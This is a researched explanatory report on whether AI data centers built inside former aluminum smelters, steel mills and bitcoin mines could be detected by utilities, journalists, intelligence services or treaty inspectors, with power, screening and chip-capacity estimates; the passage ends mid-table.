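# AI data centers at former smelters, steel mills and bitcoin mines, and whether outside observers can detect them

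## How observers find AI data centers, and why reused power might matter

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialized computer chips that train and run AI systems. The largest need as much electricity as a city. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the research group Epoch AI compares the power needs of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, with Seattle's. Only a few spots on any grid can deliver that much power to one customer. Some of them are old industrial sites, such as aluminum smelters, steel mills and bitcoin mines, and developers are now converting a number of these into AI data centers.

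Researchers want to know where the large AI data centers are so they can estimate how much computing power a company or country has. Governments that signed an agreement to limit AI would also want to check that the other side was complying. Much of the searching starts with electricity, because a company that wants several hundred megawatts usually has to request them, and both the request and the construction leave records. A company that moves into a former smelter may be able to reuse the site's power supply without making a new request.

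In *@Asianometry & Dylan Patel*, a podcast episode posted on YouTube on October 2, 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked how long China would need to build the biggest AI data center in the world. His guest Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said he thought outsiders wouldn't notice it, because China builds so many factories that one gigawatt is small by comparison. He thought the world's largest aluminum plant was in China and drew "north of 5 gigawatts alone". If the Chinese stopped making aluminum there and made AI instead, he said, "I don't know if we could tell", because they could easily start ten other aluminum mills to replace the lost metal.

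That answer mixes two arguments. The first is that China has so many large industrial power users that a gigawatt-scale site is hard to pick out, whatever stood there before. Verification researchers would call these users a reference class, meaning all the ordinary sites that look the same as an AI data center on a given signal. The second is that the smelter already receives the power, so nobody sees a new supply arrive. Patel said only that he didn't know whether outsiders could tell, although moments earlier he had called hiding such a site "very easy". He also gave the 5 GW figure from memory, qualified with "I think", and it needs to be checked against how much metal the plant makes.

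The host suggested that if China can swap out a five-gigawatt plant, the way to control Chinese AI has to be through chips. Whether observers would detect the swap therefore matters for policy.

### What a megawatt figure measures

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. A 400 MW site running at full power for a year uses about 3.5 million megawatt-hours. Epoch AI does the reverse for Seattle, dividing its yearly use of about 9 million megawatt-hours by the hours in a year to get an average of 1 GW.

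Engineers have to size a site's grid connection for its peak demand. A steel mill's arc furnace melts scrap in bursts, so the mill may have a much larger connection than its yearly energy use suggests. An observer who knows only the mill's annual consumption would underestimate the load the site could support.

Whole-site power is also higher than chip power because it includes electricity for cooling, networking and transformer losses. One of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, a cabinet that holds 72 AI chips, draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI. That comes to at least 1.4 kilowatts per chip, not counting the building's cooling. Dividing a site's total power by the wattage of a bare chip therefore overestimates the number of chips. Company announcements sometimes quote chip power and sometimes whole-site power, and they don't always specify which.

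### How a large customer gets connected

Texas is a useful example of how large customers connect to the grid, because most American utilities have handled them case by case. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, defines a large load as a customer with a peak demand of 75 MW or more at one site. The steps below come from ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025).

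The customer files an interconnection request with the company that runs the local transmission lines, giving its peak demand and the date it wants power. The company then does a load study, modeling the grid with the new customer connected under normal conditions, with equipment out of service and during a short circuit. ERCOT reviews the results. If the existing lines cannot carry the load, the study identifies the upgrades needed. The customer then signs agreements, puts up financial security and gives notice to start building, which can include a new line or a new substation (the yard of transformers that steps high-voltage power down). ERCOT adds the load to the computer model its operators use, checks that live readings from the site are accurate, and approves energization, when power first flows. The customer then raises its demand to the full amount in steps while ERCOT checks that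 it stays within its limit.

Three numbers can describe the power capacity of the same site. Contracted capacity is what the utility has agreed to supply, connected capacity is what the wires and transformers can physically deliver, and used capacity is what the site draws. A smelter that shut last year may draw almost no power but still have a substation that can deliver 400 MW, with a contract for all, part or none of that. An AI developer wants the site for its existing power allocation, which is the megawatts covered by both the contract and the wires. Wires without a contract are worth less, but they still save the developer the time it would take to build them.

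Large electricity customers can request far more power than they use. In its April 2026 monthly report, ERCOT (2026) sorted the large loads it was tracking as follows.

| Stage, April 2026 | Gigawatts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted to ERCOT yet | 321 | 72% |
| Study under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Agreements signed and security posted | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
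| Energized | 5.9 | 1.3% |
| Total | 445.8 | 100% |

Even the "energized" row overstates use, because ERCOT includes any project it has seen draw power at some point. *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent compilation of ERCOT's reports, puts the load observed operating in March 2026 at 3.9 GW, out of 9 GW approved to switch on.

### One 400 MW site, connected twice

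A developer who wants a 400 MW AI data center could buy farmland and build from nothing. She could also take over a smelter that has drawn 400 MW for forty years, remove its potlines (the long series of cells in which direct current turns alumina into aluminum) and install chips on the same site.

The evidence from the two versions falls into two main kinds. A new-load signal is evidence created when a site's operator requests or receives more grid power. An operating signal is evidence the site produces while running, regardless of when it was connected to the grid.

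| Evidence | Kind | Data center on farmland | Data center in a working smelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnection request and load study | New-load | Yes, for 400 MW | Possibly none |
| New line or substation | New-load | Usually | Perhaps only changes inside the old substation |
| Jump in local demand | New-load | 400 MW | None, apart from a dip during the refit |
| Outdoor cooling equipment | Operating | Yes | Yes |
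| Pattern of power draw | Operating | Appears where there was no load | Replaces the smelter's pattern |
| Building work | Neither | A campus on bare ground | A refit, or new halls on an industrial plot |
| Lost production | Neither | None | The aluminum stops |

The conversion weakens or removes every new-load signal but leaves the operating signals in place. It also adds a signal that a farmland site never has, the loss of the site's metal output. Local rules can restore some of the new-load signals. In Texas, for example, a converted site faces a new study mainly if it adds 75 MW or more, or moves its connection to a different circuit.

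A third case is a smelter that closed years ago. A data center that replaces it adds 400 MW to the grid's current demand, and the utility would notice at once. An outsider with regional demand figures might notice too, but could mistake the rise for a smelter restarting.

The replacement mills Patel describes would help hide a converted smelter, but they would also leave a clue. Ten new aluminum mills that replaced the output of a 5 GW plant would need roughly 5 GW themselves, and most of that would have to come through new power connections. Outsiders looking for new load would then find ten real smelters. They might still notice the aluminum industry adding plants and power while its output stayed flat. That would be odd, but it would be a weak signal in a country that builds as much as China does.

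Epoch AI comes close to the opposite view from Patel's, based on signs that a data center is operating. An AI rack draws roughly ten times the power of an ordinary server rack, so it needs liquid cooling, and the heat has to leave through outdoor chillers or cooling towers, which Epoch AI argues are large enough to identify in satellite images. AI racks in an old smelter would have to shed their heat the same way. But Epoch AI's example is Abilene, a campus already widely known to be a data center. Confirming a site like that is much easier than finding an unannounced one among thousands of industrial plants. Epoch AI also concedes that once a data center is running, outsiders often don't know who is using the computers inside.

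### Why AI developers want old connections

Smelters hold large power allocations because they use electric current around the clock to separate metal from its oxide. Steel mills with arc furnaces also need large allocations, to melt metal. Bitcoin miners earn coins by running specialized computers, and electricity is the main cost of running them, so miners sought cheap power in bulk before most AI companies did.

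Those allocations have become valuable because new ones take so long to get. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study, found that a data center takes six to twelve months to design and build, while the transmission projects to serve it take five to ten years. It quotes a veteran developer who, a few years earlier, could get power almost anywhere in the United States within a year. *Large Load Reform* (Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that developers in some regions wait as long as seven years. Many places have also run out of spare grid capacity. According to *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), almost any new large load now requires a grid upgrade. McEntush is an investor at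 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so he has reason to dislike the wait, but the laboratory also found long delays.

Latitude Media reported that requests to connect to the Texas grid totaled 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a set of slides that ERCOT's chief executive showed state senators, gives a total of about 474 GW by June 2026, roughly 90% of it for data centers. The June total is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met.

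Thomas Gleeson, the chairman of Texas's utility commission, expects that "a lot of" the requested load "will not actually come here" (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*). Developers have good reason to request power in several places and build wherever they get it first. Powell and colleagues cite analysts who think there may be ten times as many requests as data centers that get built. Kern contrasts the projects that still lack customers with a bitcoin mine of roughly 180 MW that Galaxy Digital bought, which already had power and has done better.

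An observer who relies on interconnection requests to find AI data centers will miss some conversions and spend most of the time investigating proposed sites that nobody is going to build. Signals of new load were already noisy before developers began reusing sites such as smelters.

### Who is looking, and what they can see

Patel said "we" could not tell, and the answer depends heavily on who "we" are.

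The utility sees the most. It has the interconnection request, the contract and the meter readings, and it may well negotiate with the buyer when a smelter is sold. A missing interconnection request hardly matters to the utility because it already bills the site. But its knowledge is limited to electricity. Powell and colleagues found that utilities often lack basic technical facts about their large customers, such as how fast the load can rise, and a meter doesn't record the names of a data center's customers or AI models.

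Regulators can demand information that utilities don't volunteer. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 ERCOT set out to survey 461 data centers, on the governor's orders, about their ownership, power, cooling and water. The governor had paused some grid connections until the audit was complete, which gave companies a reason to answer. ERCOT reported in December that 95% of the projects in the audit had responded, whereas McEntush counts 28 answers from 377 companies to a state survey as of June. KERA News describes the 461 as projects requesting at least 25 MW from the grid, so a converted site that requested no new power could fall outside the list.

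The public sees far less of this material. ERCOT promised to keep individual answers confidential, then asked developers for permission to publish them. By the morning of December 3, only six of more than 400 projects had indicated they were open to it, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT attributed the reluctance partly to worries about exact locations and asked for the county instead of coordinates. The secrecy extends beyond Texas. Powell and colleagues write that in many cases little information is available on which projects are in a queue, where they are or who owns them.

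Journalists therefore rely on documents a project must file locally, such as tax applications or building permits, and on people willing to talk. Developers often use code names at this stage. McEntush reports that commissioners in Hood County, Texas, had to consider tax relief for "Project Patriot" without knowing whose project it was.

Research groups and commercial trackers also use satellite images and permit databases. In a typical report, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, Cleanview, which sells this data, matched a state permit for 620 gas engines to a campus under construction for OpenAI and included a dated picture of the site. This method depends on the developer needing a permit. A data center with its own gas plant needs one for the engines, but a converted smelter that runs on its old grid connection has no engines to license, so trackers have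 to look for building work and cooling equipment.

Intelligence services can also use sharper imagery, intercepted communications and human sources, but they publish little of what they find, so outsiders can't measure how well they detect these sites. Their work matters more for a smelter in China than for one in Texas. The Chinese grid company and the plant's owner would know about a conversion from the start, but a foreign researcher can't see their records and has to rely on images, trade figures and Chinese-language documents.

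Treaty inspectors would exist only if states agreed to have them, and the agreement would determine what they could see. It could limit them to sites that governments declare, which would leave them poorly placed to find undeclared sites, those that a government was required to report but did not. It could also give them the utility's list of large customers, including those that have held their power for decades. A data center that took over a smelter's power supply would be on that list from its first day, even if it never applied for power itself.

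## What verification researchers estimate about finding sites by power use

An inspector with a utility's list of large customers would still have to work out which of them run AI chips. Several groups of researchers have studied how much power data would help, usually as part of a longer list of ways to verify an agreement between governments. They worked mainly from published building counts and the rated power of chips, and had no meter readings from suspect sites. They reached quite different conclusions, partly because they were considering sites of different sizes.

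In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues proposed energy monitoring as one of ten methods. They classed it among "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods a country can use without the other side's permission. The data would come from espionage or devices that measure activity on the grid. An analyst would then use the energy reaching a data center to estimate how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) its chips had performed, and compare the result with the limit in the agreement. Wasil and colleagues warned that coarse measurements might catch only large violations, and that the conversion from energy to FLOP needed more research.

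The conversion also works only if the analyst already knows that the building is a data center. For a working aluminum smelter, the same formula would give a large amount of computing that doesn't exist. Energy data can therefore show that a site is too small to break a limit, but high energy use doesn't show that it does. Wasil and colleagues recognized part of this problem when they listed, among the weaknesses of unilateral methods, that a data center could be disguised as another high-energy facility, such as a power plant.

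Verification researchers take their precedent for energy monitoring from economists, who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected that the growth figures were too high. The economists could do this because growth and energy consumption ought to move together. Someone looking for a converted smelter would likewise need a second number, such as the plant's metal output, to compare with its electricity use.

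### How small a site the search has to find

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) make the most sceptical case against power monitoring. They assume that the violator is a government willing to spend billions of dollars and able to use distributed training, in which several separate data centers work together to train one AI model. A training run that needs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could then be split across 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. They argue that a government could afford this even if it made the run 30% more expensive.

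Each of those sites would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which Scher and Thiergart consider too little to reveal a secret data center. They add that the computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. At that rate of improvement, chips three years newer would do the same work on about 32 MW.

The researchers would rather track chips, which come from fewer than 20 fabrication plants. They expect that searching for secret data centers is "unlikely to be the load-bearing part" of any verification system. They suggest that detection may work, however, if the agreement only covers data centers with more than 50,000 AI chips, which would use about 65 MW by their own power figure. They give the 50,000-chip threshold as an example without deriving it, and they say they have low confidence in most of their feasibility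 ratings. Still, many of the smelters and bitcoin mines that developers want are larger than 65 MW, so detection may work for the sites that matter most for conversions.

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, writing that large-scale power data "can certainly help reveal undisclosed data centers". In their scheme, a government declares its data centers, and the other side compares the declaration with what it knows about the electrical grid, looking for large undeclared loads. Scher is also a co-author, though according to the report, its authors don't all agree with every claim in it.

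The two positions are partly compatible. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone can pick a 6 MW cluster out of a whole country. Harack and colleagues propose a cross-check on a list, which would be useful even if it caught only the big omissions. But they also assume, pessimistically, that distributed training will work well and that small data centers will therefore matter. The cross-check would then need a grid map that shows loads of a few megawatts, and Harack and colleagues recognize that states guard such maps because they show an enemy what to attack.

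Harack and colleagues suggest a technical way around this. The inspected country would enter its declared grid structure, and the inspecting country its own estimates, into a secure computing system that both trust. The system would release only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the declaration omits a large load. They see two ways this could leak information. The inspecting country could craft its entries so that the answers reveal more of the grid than it should learn, and the inspected country could infer from the answers how much the other side's intelligence services already know. They conclude that the technique has significant potential and needs more study. They base the "certainly" in their claim on reasoning, and cite Wasil and colleagues for the usefulness of coarse power data.

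In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose power meters inside data centers that inspectors already know about, to help check that the declared computing adds up to what the chips could have done. To verify that nobody has a hidden data center, they rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies, though they describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear. They include satellite images and open-source information only as less robust supplements.

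### Where a 10 MW load disappears

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a more detailed estimate. It compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and finds that five include monitoring power consumption. It then estimates the facility size at which each detection method stops working, called its breaking point. Size is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing performance.

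Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the size of a facility's electrical load doesn't identify it as AI. A data center draws a high, flat amount of electricity day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use far more in the daytime. That difference rules out most buildings, but not other customers that run around the clock. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW continuously. A utility can see a load of that size, but it is similar to those of smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers.

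Verification researchers cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. The range has only 70% confidence and probably misses many company-owned and Chinese sites. They add 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US Energy Information Administration has identified, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. These mines average 75 MW each, so a 10 MW AI site would be small compared with the average American mine.

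The table below combines their load figures with their ratings for power monitoring. The 100 MW figure in the top row is scaled up from their estimate for the row below.

| Site size (H100-equivalents) | Steady draw | Ordinary sites with a similar load | Rating if nobody hides the site | Rating under active concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | No count given | Works | Works in part |
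| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 data centers, plus mines, smelters, chip factories and mills | Works in part | Fails |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores | Works in part | Fails |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone | Fails | Fails |

The top row matters most for someone worried about converted smelters, and it has the least analysis behind it. Koopmanschap and Barten trace how the power signature weakens from 10,000 H100-equivalents downward, but they don't count how many ordinary customers draw a steady 100 MW. Whether "works" is right depends on that number. It probably is right in a region with two such customers, but it may not be in a Chinese province with dozens of heavy industrial plants.

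Koopmanschap and Barten rate sites that someone deliberately hides and sites that nobody hides in separate columns, but a bitcoin mine that switches to AI for commercial reasons falls between the two. Its owner may not intend to deceive anyone, but the utility still sees an existing customer using a familiar amount of power. In a screen based only on the size and steadiness of the load, this conversion is as hard to spot as one that is deliberately hidden.

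Koopmanschap and Barten also make every rating in the power row conditional on the utility's cooperation. This contradicts Wasil and colleagues, who treated energy monitoring as something a country could do alone. Stolen grid data would remove the need for cooperation, but a treaty designer can't plan on a steady supply of it. Cooperation is least reliable when a government is hiding the site, which is also when verification matters most, because the outside verifier must rely on records from a company that the government can pressure. Satellite monitoring doesn't need the utility's cooperation, and Koopmanschap and Barten rate it higher than power monitoring at 10,000 H100-equivalents. They say the resulting floor of about 10 MW comes from one open experiment with satellite images.

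The researchers think observers could find most unconcealed facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents by combining methods. With concealment, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect a site at the top of that range to be difficult to hide. They describe concealment as under-researched and highly uncertain, and they note that intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't show up in open research. The range reflects the limits of public detection methods and is not an estimate of how many hidden sites exist.

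Koopmanschap and Barten set an upper limit on the size of a hidden site by counting chips instead of estimating power use. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. The limit assumes that no chip with a known owner is in a hidden building, which is doubtful when the owner is a company that answers to the government under suspicion. Such a company's chips could be counted correctly even if some of them were in a former smelter that nobody has listed.

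Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracked every new chip from the factory, inspectors would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. A smelter converted before then would be harder to detect than one converted later, because the later conversion would need chips that had escaped the tracking, giving observers a second chance to catch it.

### Ordinary buildings with extraordinary connections

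Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (September 2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a government might hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They calculated how much the waste heat would warm the sea surface, how far away a microphone could pick up the hum of the electrical transformers, and how visible the cable-laying ships would be. They concluded that the seabed is an unlikely hiding place, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs by hand.

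The paper's conclusion compares seabed data centers with alternatives on land. According to the paper, disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building presents "an even lower barrier", since equipment can arrive in normal shipments, staff attract no attention and there is little unusual construction, though such a building may be easier to detect once it exists. The paper calculates heat and sound only for the seabed, not for buildings on land, so its ranking is an informed judgment rather than a test result.

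The comparison also leaves out the industrial building's power supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that their seabed cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW and discuss the submarine cable that would carry it, but for the industrial building they mention deliveries, staff and construction. An ordinary warehouse's grid connection is far smaller than 150 MW, so a developer would have to request a larger one, generate power on site, or find one of the few industrial buildings that already have a large power allocation.

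Estimates of the power needed for 100,000 H100s also differ. Teague and colleagues estimate that the chips alone take about 70 MW, and that servers and network equipment bring the total close to 150 MW. Scher and Thiergart estimate 130 MW, and the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten use implies about 100 MW. The same site could therefore look 50% larger under one paper's assumptions than under another's.

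Splitting a project into small sites helps hide it among thousands of commercial customers, which is the danger Scher and Thiergart describe. Keeping it in one converted smelter puts it on a short list of very large power customers, but it can avoid suspicion there because every customer on the list has a good reason to use so much power. Patel argues that China has many such customers, so the list there is longer.

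### What a flagged site is worth

If an agency does obtain the list and can screen it, it still has to judge how much to trust an alarm. The example below shows the arithmetic with invented numbers.

A country has 1,000 large, steady electricity consumers, and exactly one of them is an undeclared AI data center. The agency has a screen that flags the AI site 95% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary sites. These sound like good error rates. But 5% of 999 ordinary sites is about 50 false alarms, against at most one true one. The chance that any particular flagged site is the AI data center is

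0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 999) ≈ 1.9%.

The agency then applies a second check to the flagged sites. This check detects the AI site 90% of the time and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary sites, and its errors are independent of the first screen's. The table shows the average number of sites remaining at each stage.

| Stage | Undeclared site | Ordinary sites | Chance that a remaining site is the undeclared one |
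|---|---|---|---|
| Before any screen | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| After the first screen | 0.95 | About 50 | About 2% |
| After the second, independent check | 0.86 | About 1 | About 46% |

A 2% chance is nearly twenty times better than the starting point, and the agency has about 51 sites to examine instead of 1,000. Whether 51 is manageable depends on how many inspections the agreement allows. Wasil and colleagues mention the New START nuclear treaty, which provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. At that pace the agency would need almost three years to visit every flagged site. After the second check it would have about two sites left and could visit both in a week.

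But the two checks together catch the undeclared site only 85.5% of the time, so in about one case in seven the agency's short list doesn't contain it. The example also assumes that there is a site to find. If the country has no undeclared site, the two checks will still wrongly flag about one site on average.

The chance that a flagged site is the undeclared one depends as much on the number of comparable power consumers as on the quality of the screen. If the undeclared site is so large that only 100 consumers in the country are comparable, each site flagged by the same first screen has a 16% chance of being the undeclared one, and the second check raises that to about 90%. This is the basis for the more hopeful view of very large sites. With 10,000 comparable consumers, the chance after the first screen is about 0.2%.

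The weakest assumption in the example is that the second check is independent of the first. Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar assumption when they recommend combining power data with satellite and aerial images as independent channels. That seems fair for telling a data center from a hotel. But a bitcoin mine draws heavy, steady power and also has a lot of cooling equipment outside, so it could trigger a false alarm on both checks. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the ordinary sites that had fooled the first, instead of 2% of them, the final chance would be about 3%, not 46%. To benefit from a second check, the agency would need one that separates AI from the customers still on its list.

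## How much computing the old power connections could support

The worry about converted sites is most serious for very large ones, so it matters how many megawatts the old plants really have. An outsider can estimate this for an aluminum smelter from published figures, because the cells run day and night and use electricity roughly in proportion to the metal they make:

average power in MW = tonnes per year × MWh per tonne ÷ 8,760 hours in a year

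### Hawesville as a test of the formula

The closed Century Aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, is a good test because its new owner, the data center developer TeraWulf, has published the size of the power connection. Century Aluminum (2009) gave the plant's full capacity as about 244,000 tonnes a year from five potlines, and the company's *2021 Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, lists 250,000 tonnes. The 2% difference is too small to matter here.

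The energy per tonne follows mostly from chemistry. Each aluminum atom needs three electrons, so a tonne of metal takes about 2.98 million ampere-hours of charge. A typical cell runs at around 4.3 volts and wastes perhaps 7% of its current, which gives

2.98 × 4.3 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 13.8 MWh of direct current per tonne.

The plant also loses some power converting alternating current to direct current, and it has to run fans and pollution controls, which brings an older smelter to about 14 or 15 MWh per tonne. World totals give a similar figure. AlCircle's *The geography of green aluminium*, a trade-press article, reports that smelters worldwide use up to about 950 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 950 million MWh, a year. SMM's *H1 2025* (2025) puts world output at 36.459 million tonnes for half a year, or about 73 million for a full one. Dividing the power use by the output gives 13 MWh per tonne, a little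 lower than the estimate for an older plant, but the 950 TWh is a rough number.

At 250,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, the Hawesville smelter would have averaged 400 MW if it used 14 MWh per tonne and 428 MW if it used 15. TeraWulf (2026) reports about 480 MW of existing power at the site. The energy plan that TeraWulf (2026) submitted to Kentucky in August lists 482 MW, on the same transmission lines that used to serve the smelter.

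The formula's estimate is therefore 50 to 80 MW too low. Part of the gap is probably electricity that the energy figure leaves out. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity*, which defines the industry's standard measure, excludes electricity for casting metal and for making carbon anodes, the blocks that carry current into the cells. Century makes its anodes on site at all its American smelters. The rest may be spare capacity, since a utility has to plan for a plant's highest demand. For a site like this, it seems reasonable to treat the estimate as a minimum and expect the real connection to be 10 to 20% larger.

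Using the wrong tonnage causes a bigger error. Hawesville made only 172,000 tonnes in 2021, while Century was still bringing idle potlines back, which works out to 275 to 295 MW under the formula, or about 60% of the connection's capacity. Century's Mt. Holly smelter in South Carolina made 88,000 tonnes that year with a capacity of 229,000. An observer estimating what a site could support should start from the plant's design capacity rather than last year's output.

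The 482 MW is also only the capacity of the wires. Big Rivers, the local power cooperative, will buy the electricity on the regional market instead of generating it at its own plants. In a grid emergency, the contract lets Big Rivers cut the data center's supply before that of ordinary customers, so TeraWulf can't count on the full amount at all times.

### Is there a 5 GW smelter?

We can check Dylan Patel's claim that a Chinese aluminum plant uses "north of 5 gigawatts" by converting the power into aluminum output. A plant that draws 5 GW all year uses 43.8 TWh. At 14 MWh per tonne, it would make 3.1 million tonnes of aluminum, about 4% of the world's supply, on one site.

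Patel's figure is much larger than those for the big smelters whose size is well known. Aluminium Bahrain, often described as the largest smelter outside China, makes about 1.6 million tonnes a year, which takes roughly 2.6 GW. The US Geological Survey (USGS 2026) reports a new smelter in North Kalimantan, Indonesia, with a capacity of 500,000 tonnes a year, or about 800 MW. China Hongqiao, one of the world's biggest producers, can make around 6 million tonnes a year, but at several plants in Shandong and Yunnan. Patel's figure would fit a company's neighboring plants taken together much better than a single smelter.

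His argument doesn't need the full 5 GW, though. A 2 GW smelter would still have more power than OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, which *Hype or Hyperscale* (Grid Status, 2026) lists at a planned 1.2 GW. Size matters more for the search, because an inspector would have fewer 5 GW plants to check in China than 500 MW plants.

S&P Global (2026) repeats a similar exaggeration from Matt Meenan of the Aluminum Association, an American trade group, who said a single smelter requires about 11 TWh of electricity a year, roughly as much as Boston uses. That is an average load of 1,256 MW, enough to make about 750,000 tonnes of aluminum a year. But the same article puts total American output at 670,000 tonnes, from four smelters, which together would use only 9 to 10 TWh. Meenan's figure could describe a very large new plant, but no American smelter that exists today.

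The four working smelters together draw about 1.1 GW on average, slightly less than Abilene alone is due to draw. The United States made 3.7 million tonnes of aluminum in 2000, when it had 25 smelters, and the fall in output since then has cut power demand by about 5 GW. Some of that transmission capacity must have gone to other customers by now, so 5 GW is an upper limit on what developers could recover from smelters that closed after 2000.

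### Steel mills need less energy and have higher peaks

Melting a tonne of scrap steel in an arc furnace takes about 0.4 MWh, roughly 1/35 of the energy needed to make a tonne of aluminum. A simplified example with typical numbers shows how far a mill's peak power exceeds its average.

Suppose a mill makes a million tonnes of steel a year in one 150-tonne furnace. Each batch uses 60 MWh and melts in 35 minutes, and the crew then spends 15 minutes emptying and refilling the furnace.

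| Period | Average furnace power |
|---|---|
| While the furnace is melting | 103 MW |
| Over a full 50-minute cycle | 72 MW |
| Over the whole year, including shutdowns | 46 MW |

The utility has to build for the 103 MW. A data center drawing that much constantly would use more than twice as much energy as the mill did. Some equipment that handles a furnace's bursts may overheat under a constant load, and the utility may have relied on the mill's pauses or on being able to switch the mill off when the grid was short of power. The capacity a developer could use is therefore between 46 and 103 MW, depending on the contract and the transformers.

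### Bitcoin mines

A bitcoin mine is easier to assess, because its machines draw a nearly constant amount of power whenever they run. The US Energy Information Administration counted 137 American mines, which average 75 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten note that individual sites among them go up to 500 MW, about the same as Hawesville.

The mines' combined 10,275 MW could support at most 21 sites the size of Hawesville, and only if the other mines used no power. They do use power, so the real number must be far lower. The mine that Galaxy Digital bought, at about 180 MW, was more than twice the average size.

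Still, the mines' combined 10 GW is about twice what American smelters have stopped using since 2000. It is also about twice the 5 GW that Epoch AI estimated all American AI data centers were drawing when it published its guide to them.

### From megawatts to chips

Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 130 MW for 100,000 H100s comes to 1.3 kW per chip. Nvidia rates its server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kW, or just under 1.3 kW per chip, so the estimate appears to cover the servers but not the building's cooling. The Hawesville project suggests how much to add. Quartz (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has leased about 401 MW of "critical IT load" there, meaning power that reaches the computers. Dividing 482 MW of grid power by 401 MW gives an overhead factor of 1.2. TeraWulf's energy plan lists about 370 MW of computing capacity, which would make the factor 1.3.

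With a factor of 1.2, 100,000 H100s need about 156 MW from the grid, and Hawesville could run about 309,000 of them.

Newer chips do more computing with the same power. Nvidia's NVL72 rack needs at least 1.4 kW for each of its Blackwell chips, but a Blackwell does roughly 2.5 times the work of an H100. With the same overhead factor, that is about 0.67 kW of grid power per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's planned Fairwater data center to need 3.3 GW and hold about 5 million H100-equivalents, which works out to 0.66 kW each.

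Hawesville would then hold about 730,000 H100-equivalents. If the racks draw 130 kW rather than 100 kW, the estimate would fall by about a quarter. The table uses the same two conversions for the other sites.

| Site | Grid power | H100 chips it could run | H100-equivalents with Blackwell-class chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's Chinese smelter, if it exists | 5,000 MW | 3.2 million | 7.6 million |
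| Aluminium Bahrain | About 2,600 MW* | 1.7 million | 3.9 million |
| New smelter in North Kalimantan | About 800 MW* | 510,000 | 1.2 million |
| Largest American mining sites | Up to 500 MW | 320,000 | 760,000 |
| Hawesville | 482 MW | 309,000 | 730,000 |
| Century's Sebree smelter, Kentucky | About 350 MW* | 225,000 | 530,000 |
| Galaxy Digital's mine when it was bought | About 180 MW | 115,000 | 270,000 |
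| Example steel mill, at its peak | About 100 MW | 64,000 | 150,000 |
| Average American mining site | 75 MW | 48,000 | 114,000 |

*Calculated from tonnage at 14 MWh per tonne, so the real connection is probably larger.

The table assumes that a developer could fill the whole connection with chips, but some sites might not have enough land. Abilene has 875 acres for its planned 1.2 GW, and TeraWulf counts a little over 250 buildable acres at Hawesville. To use its whole connection, Hawesville would have to fit about 40% more power onto each acre than Abilene, which looks feasible but would leave less room to expand.

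### Which sites could train a frontier model

Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that the computing used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. If training clusters grow at the same rate, the largest training run would need about 500,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2026 and 2.5 million by mid-2027. Epoch AI warns that the 2027 figure could be too high, because developers may also train for longer on fewer chips.

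| Training run | H100-equivalents | Grid power with Blackwell-class chips | Old sites that could host it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 100,000 | 66 MW | Nearly all in the table above, including the average mine |
| Mid-2026, on trend | 500,000 | 330 MW | Smelters making over about 200,000 tonnes a year, and the largest mines |
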